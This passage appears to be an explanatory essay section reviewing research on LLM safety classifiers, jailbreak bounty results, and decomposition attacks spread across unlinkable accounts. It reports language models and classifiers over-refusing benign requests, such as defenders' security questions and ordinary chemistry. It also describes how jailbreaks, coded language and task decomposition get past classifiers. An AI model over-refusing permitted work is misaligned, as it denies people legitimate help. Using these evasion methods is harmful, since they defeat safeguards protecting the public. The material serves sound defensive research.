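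Cunningham and colleagues compared four later systems. The "last generation" system classifies requests and answers separately. The exchange classifier evaluates each answer together with the request. In the two-stage system, a small classifier screens everything and a larger one evaluates only what the small one flags. The production system replaces the small classifier with a probe, a classifier that uses very little compute and takes the language model's internal activations as input. It then combines the probe's score with the larger classifier's.

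Testers tried to get answers to eight harmful questions. In the table, an attack is serious if it produced answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Serious attacks found | Test queries | Attacks per million queries | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
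| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

These counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious attacks on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between tests. Experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system.

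Still, the systems with fewer known weaknesses also refused less ordinary traffic than the last generation did. Much of the improvement probably came from new information rather than stricter thresholds. An answer in coded language can look harmless until the classifier processes it together with the request that set up the code. The probe also adds information, because external classifiers' scores agree more closely with each other than with the probe's scores.

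### A million benign requests

At a false-refusal rate of 0.1%, a system that receives a million benign requests refuses 1,000 of them. If the same traffic also contains 100 harmful requests and the classifier catches 95, only 95 of its 1,095 refusals, or about 9%, are correct. The system would refuse 440,000 of the million benign requests at the prototype's rate and 500 at the production system's rate.

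The production system's probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, many more requests than the system refuses. Sending a harmless request onward only uses some extra computing time, so the probe can be much stricter than the system as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues mention a related design at OpenAI, where a fast first classifier checks whether the content concerns a sensitive topic such as biology.

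Some users can face a much higher false-positive rate than the average over all traffic. The chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard exam set and 26% of those in a much harder one. They also blocked 3.4% of ordinary conversations about chemistry, in addition to the 3.6% that the language model refused.

Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, studied 2,390 requests for help from students defending computer systems in a competition. Language models refused 12.2% of these requests, and were 2.72 times as likely to refuse those with words such as "exploit" or "payload" as those without. These refusals came from the models themselves, not from separate classifiers, but a classifier that reads one request at a time has the same difficulty telling an attacker from a defender.

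Developers can reduce the harm of a false alarm by giving a weaker answer instead of none. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters switched flagged conversations to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" initially triggered the switch, and attributes the strictness to the new model's hacking ability. According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic expected the switch in fewer than 5% of sessions. That could still mean nearly 50,000 switches per million sessions, far more than the production system's 500 refusals per million requests, although sessions and requests are different units.

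### What gets past a strict classifier

False refusal rates measure how often a classifier blocks benign requests, not how closely successful attacks resemble them. No published study seems to have run the same safety classifier at two thresholds and compared the attacks that passed at each.

The published rates show that attempted jailbreaks as a whole are easy to separate from benign requests. The chemical-weapons system stopped 95.6% of the automated jailbreaks and refused about 7% of ordinary chemistry conversations, counting the model's own refusals. The total variation distance between the jailbreaks and the ordinary conversations is therefore at least about 0.89, subject to sampling error. But the 4.4% of jailbreaks that succeeded could be much closer to benign requests.

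Testers reported that the most successful attacks on the prototype reworded harmful questions as innocuous ones or drew out very long answers that happened to include some of the required details. This is consistent with the proposed trade-off.

However, imitating benign requests also made the attacks less harmful. When Sharma and colleagues gave a sample of the testers' prompts to a model with no safety training, only about 16% produced a harmful answer. They think the testers changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. A harmful request may have to keep some content that benign requests lack, just as a malicious PDF must keep a working exploit.

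Attacks on the last-generation system, which refused far less traffic, were more conspicuous. Some scattered the parts of a request through a longer text, and others made the model answer in disguised language. Two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. These exchanges are unlike ordinary conversations, and the exchange classifier blocked more of them without refusing more benign traffic.

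Successful attacks on the stricter system therefore seem to have looked more ordinary, as Sethi and colleagues would predict. The two systems also differed in their training, questions and testers, so strictness may not be the only reason.

### Harmful tasks in pieces

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) comes closest to a direct measurement. It compares jailbreaks with decomposition attacks, in which an attacker divides a harmful task into questions that each look harmless, then combines the answers. In a plot of a small language model's internal representations of the prompts, jailbreaks lay near harmful questions that other models refuse, while the decomposed questions lay mostly near benign ones. Dividing a task further made the questions look more benign. Classifiers that judged one prompt at a time were also significantly worse at identifying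 the decomposed questions than the jailbreaks.

Brown and colleagues then attacked seven language models with 50 harmful multiple-choice biology questions. The table gives the share answered correctly, using the best result for each type of attack.

| Model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Best decomposition attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
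| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 71% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 86% | 82% |

The models near the top refused most of the direct questions. Brown and colleagues conclude that decomposition is most effective against the safest models. Decomposition did far better than any jailbreak against GPT-5, which strongly supports this conclusion, while jailbreaks did slightly better against the two most permissive models. But the two types of attack did equally well against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was almost as strict as GPT-5.

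Part of GPT-5's gap may also come from lucky guesses. In a decomposition attack, a small model without safeguards always chooses a final answer and is sometimes right by chance, while a refusal counts as wrong. The strictness here comes from the models' own refusals, not from a separate classifier.

Dividing a task into pieces often fails to make every piece acceptable. Many pieces were still recognisable, and GPT-5 answered only 48% of them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42%.

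A better classifier might still separate the pieces from benign questions. *BioFirewall* (2026) illustrates how much the measured separation can depend on the detector. It asked language models to screen 100 biological sequences standing in for toxins and 100 benign ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the benign sequences. Treating refusal as a detector gives a lower limit of 0.20 on the total variation distance between the two groups, before allowing for sampling error. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18, which raises the limit to 0.53 for the same sequences.

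### Looking across many requests

Requests that look harmless alone may reveal their purpose together. Brown and colleagues cite a threat report about people who used language models to apply for jobs under false identities. A request for a cover letter is ordinary, but a long series of requests covering every stage of several fraudulent applications is suspicious. Brown and colleagues propose stateful defences, which keep a record of each user's requests and block the user when the record suggests misuse, and report promising results. The method depends on the attacker continuing to use an account the provider can recognise.

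*TwinGate* (2026) tries to avoid relying on accounts by linking requests that appear to serve the same purpose, whoever sent them. It reports much better results than earlier defences, both those that judge each request separately and those that keep a history.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) examines the limits of this approach when an attacker sends each piece of a task from an identity that the provider can't connect to the others, then combines the answers elsewhere. If three accounts each ask for one piece, the provider sees the same requests whether the accounts belong to one attacker or to three unrelated users. Any defence that uses only those requests must therefore act the same way in both cases, even if it knows exactly what each answer could contribute to a harmful task.

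The provider can still defend itself if benign users who ask for the same pieces have long-standing accounts, because the attacker's new accounts will stand out. If benign requests also come from new accounts, blocking more attacks means refusing more benign users. Sun and colleagues prove that if the attacker can retry and learn from each decision, his success rate approaches 100% under any fixed, low limit on false refusals.

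The tasks tested have about four pieces each. Suppose a defence blocks 1% of benign requests for these pieces and can't tell the attacker's requests from them. If its decisions are independent, all four of the attacker's pieces get through about 96% of the time. To cut that to 50%, the defence would have to refuse about 16% of the matching benign requests. One retry for each blocked piece would then raise the attacker's success rate to about 90%.

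Sun and colleagues tested ten defences on 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 benign requests that asked for pieces of those tasks. They allowed each defence to refuse at most 1% of those benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or refused too many benign requests. These limits were generous compared with deployed systems. If 2% of benign requests asked for pieces of a harmful task, the limits would allow up to 5,100 refusals per million benign requests, about ten times the rate of Anthropic's production system.

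This is data nullification at the level of single requests, but it occurs in the tests because Sun and colleagues chose tasks whose pieces are acceptable on their own. The tests don't measure how many real harmful tasks can be divided this way, or whether a stricter classifier makes attackers use this method more often.

A provider can review past conversations to find training examples and accounts to close, but it can't take back an answer an attacker has already received. Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable identity checks, a cost for creating new accounts or control over how people use the answers. They acknowledge that stronger identity checks would reduce access and privacy for benign users.
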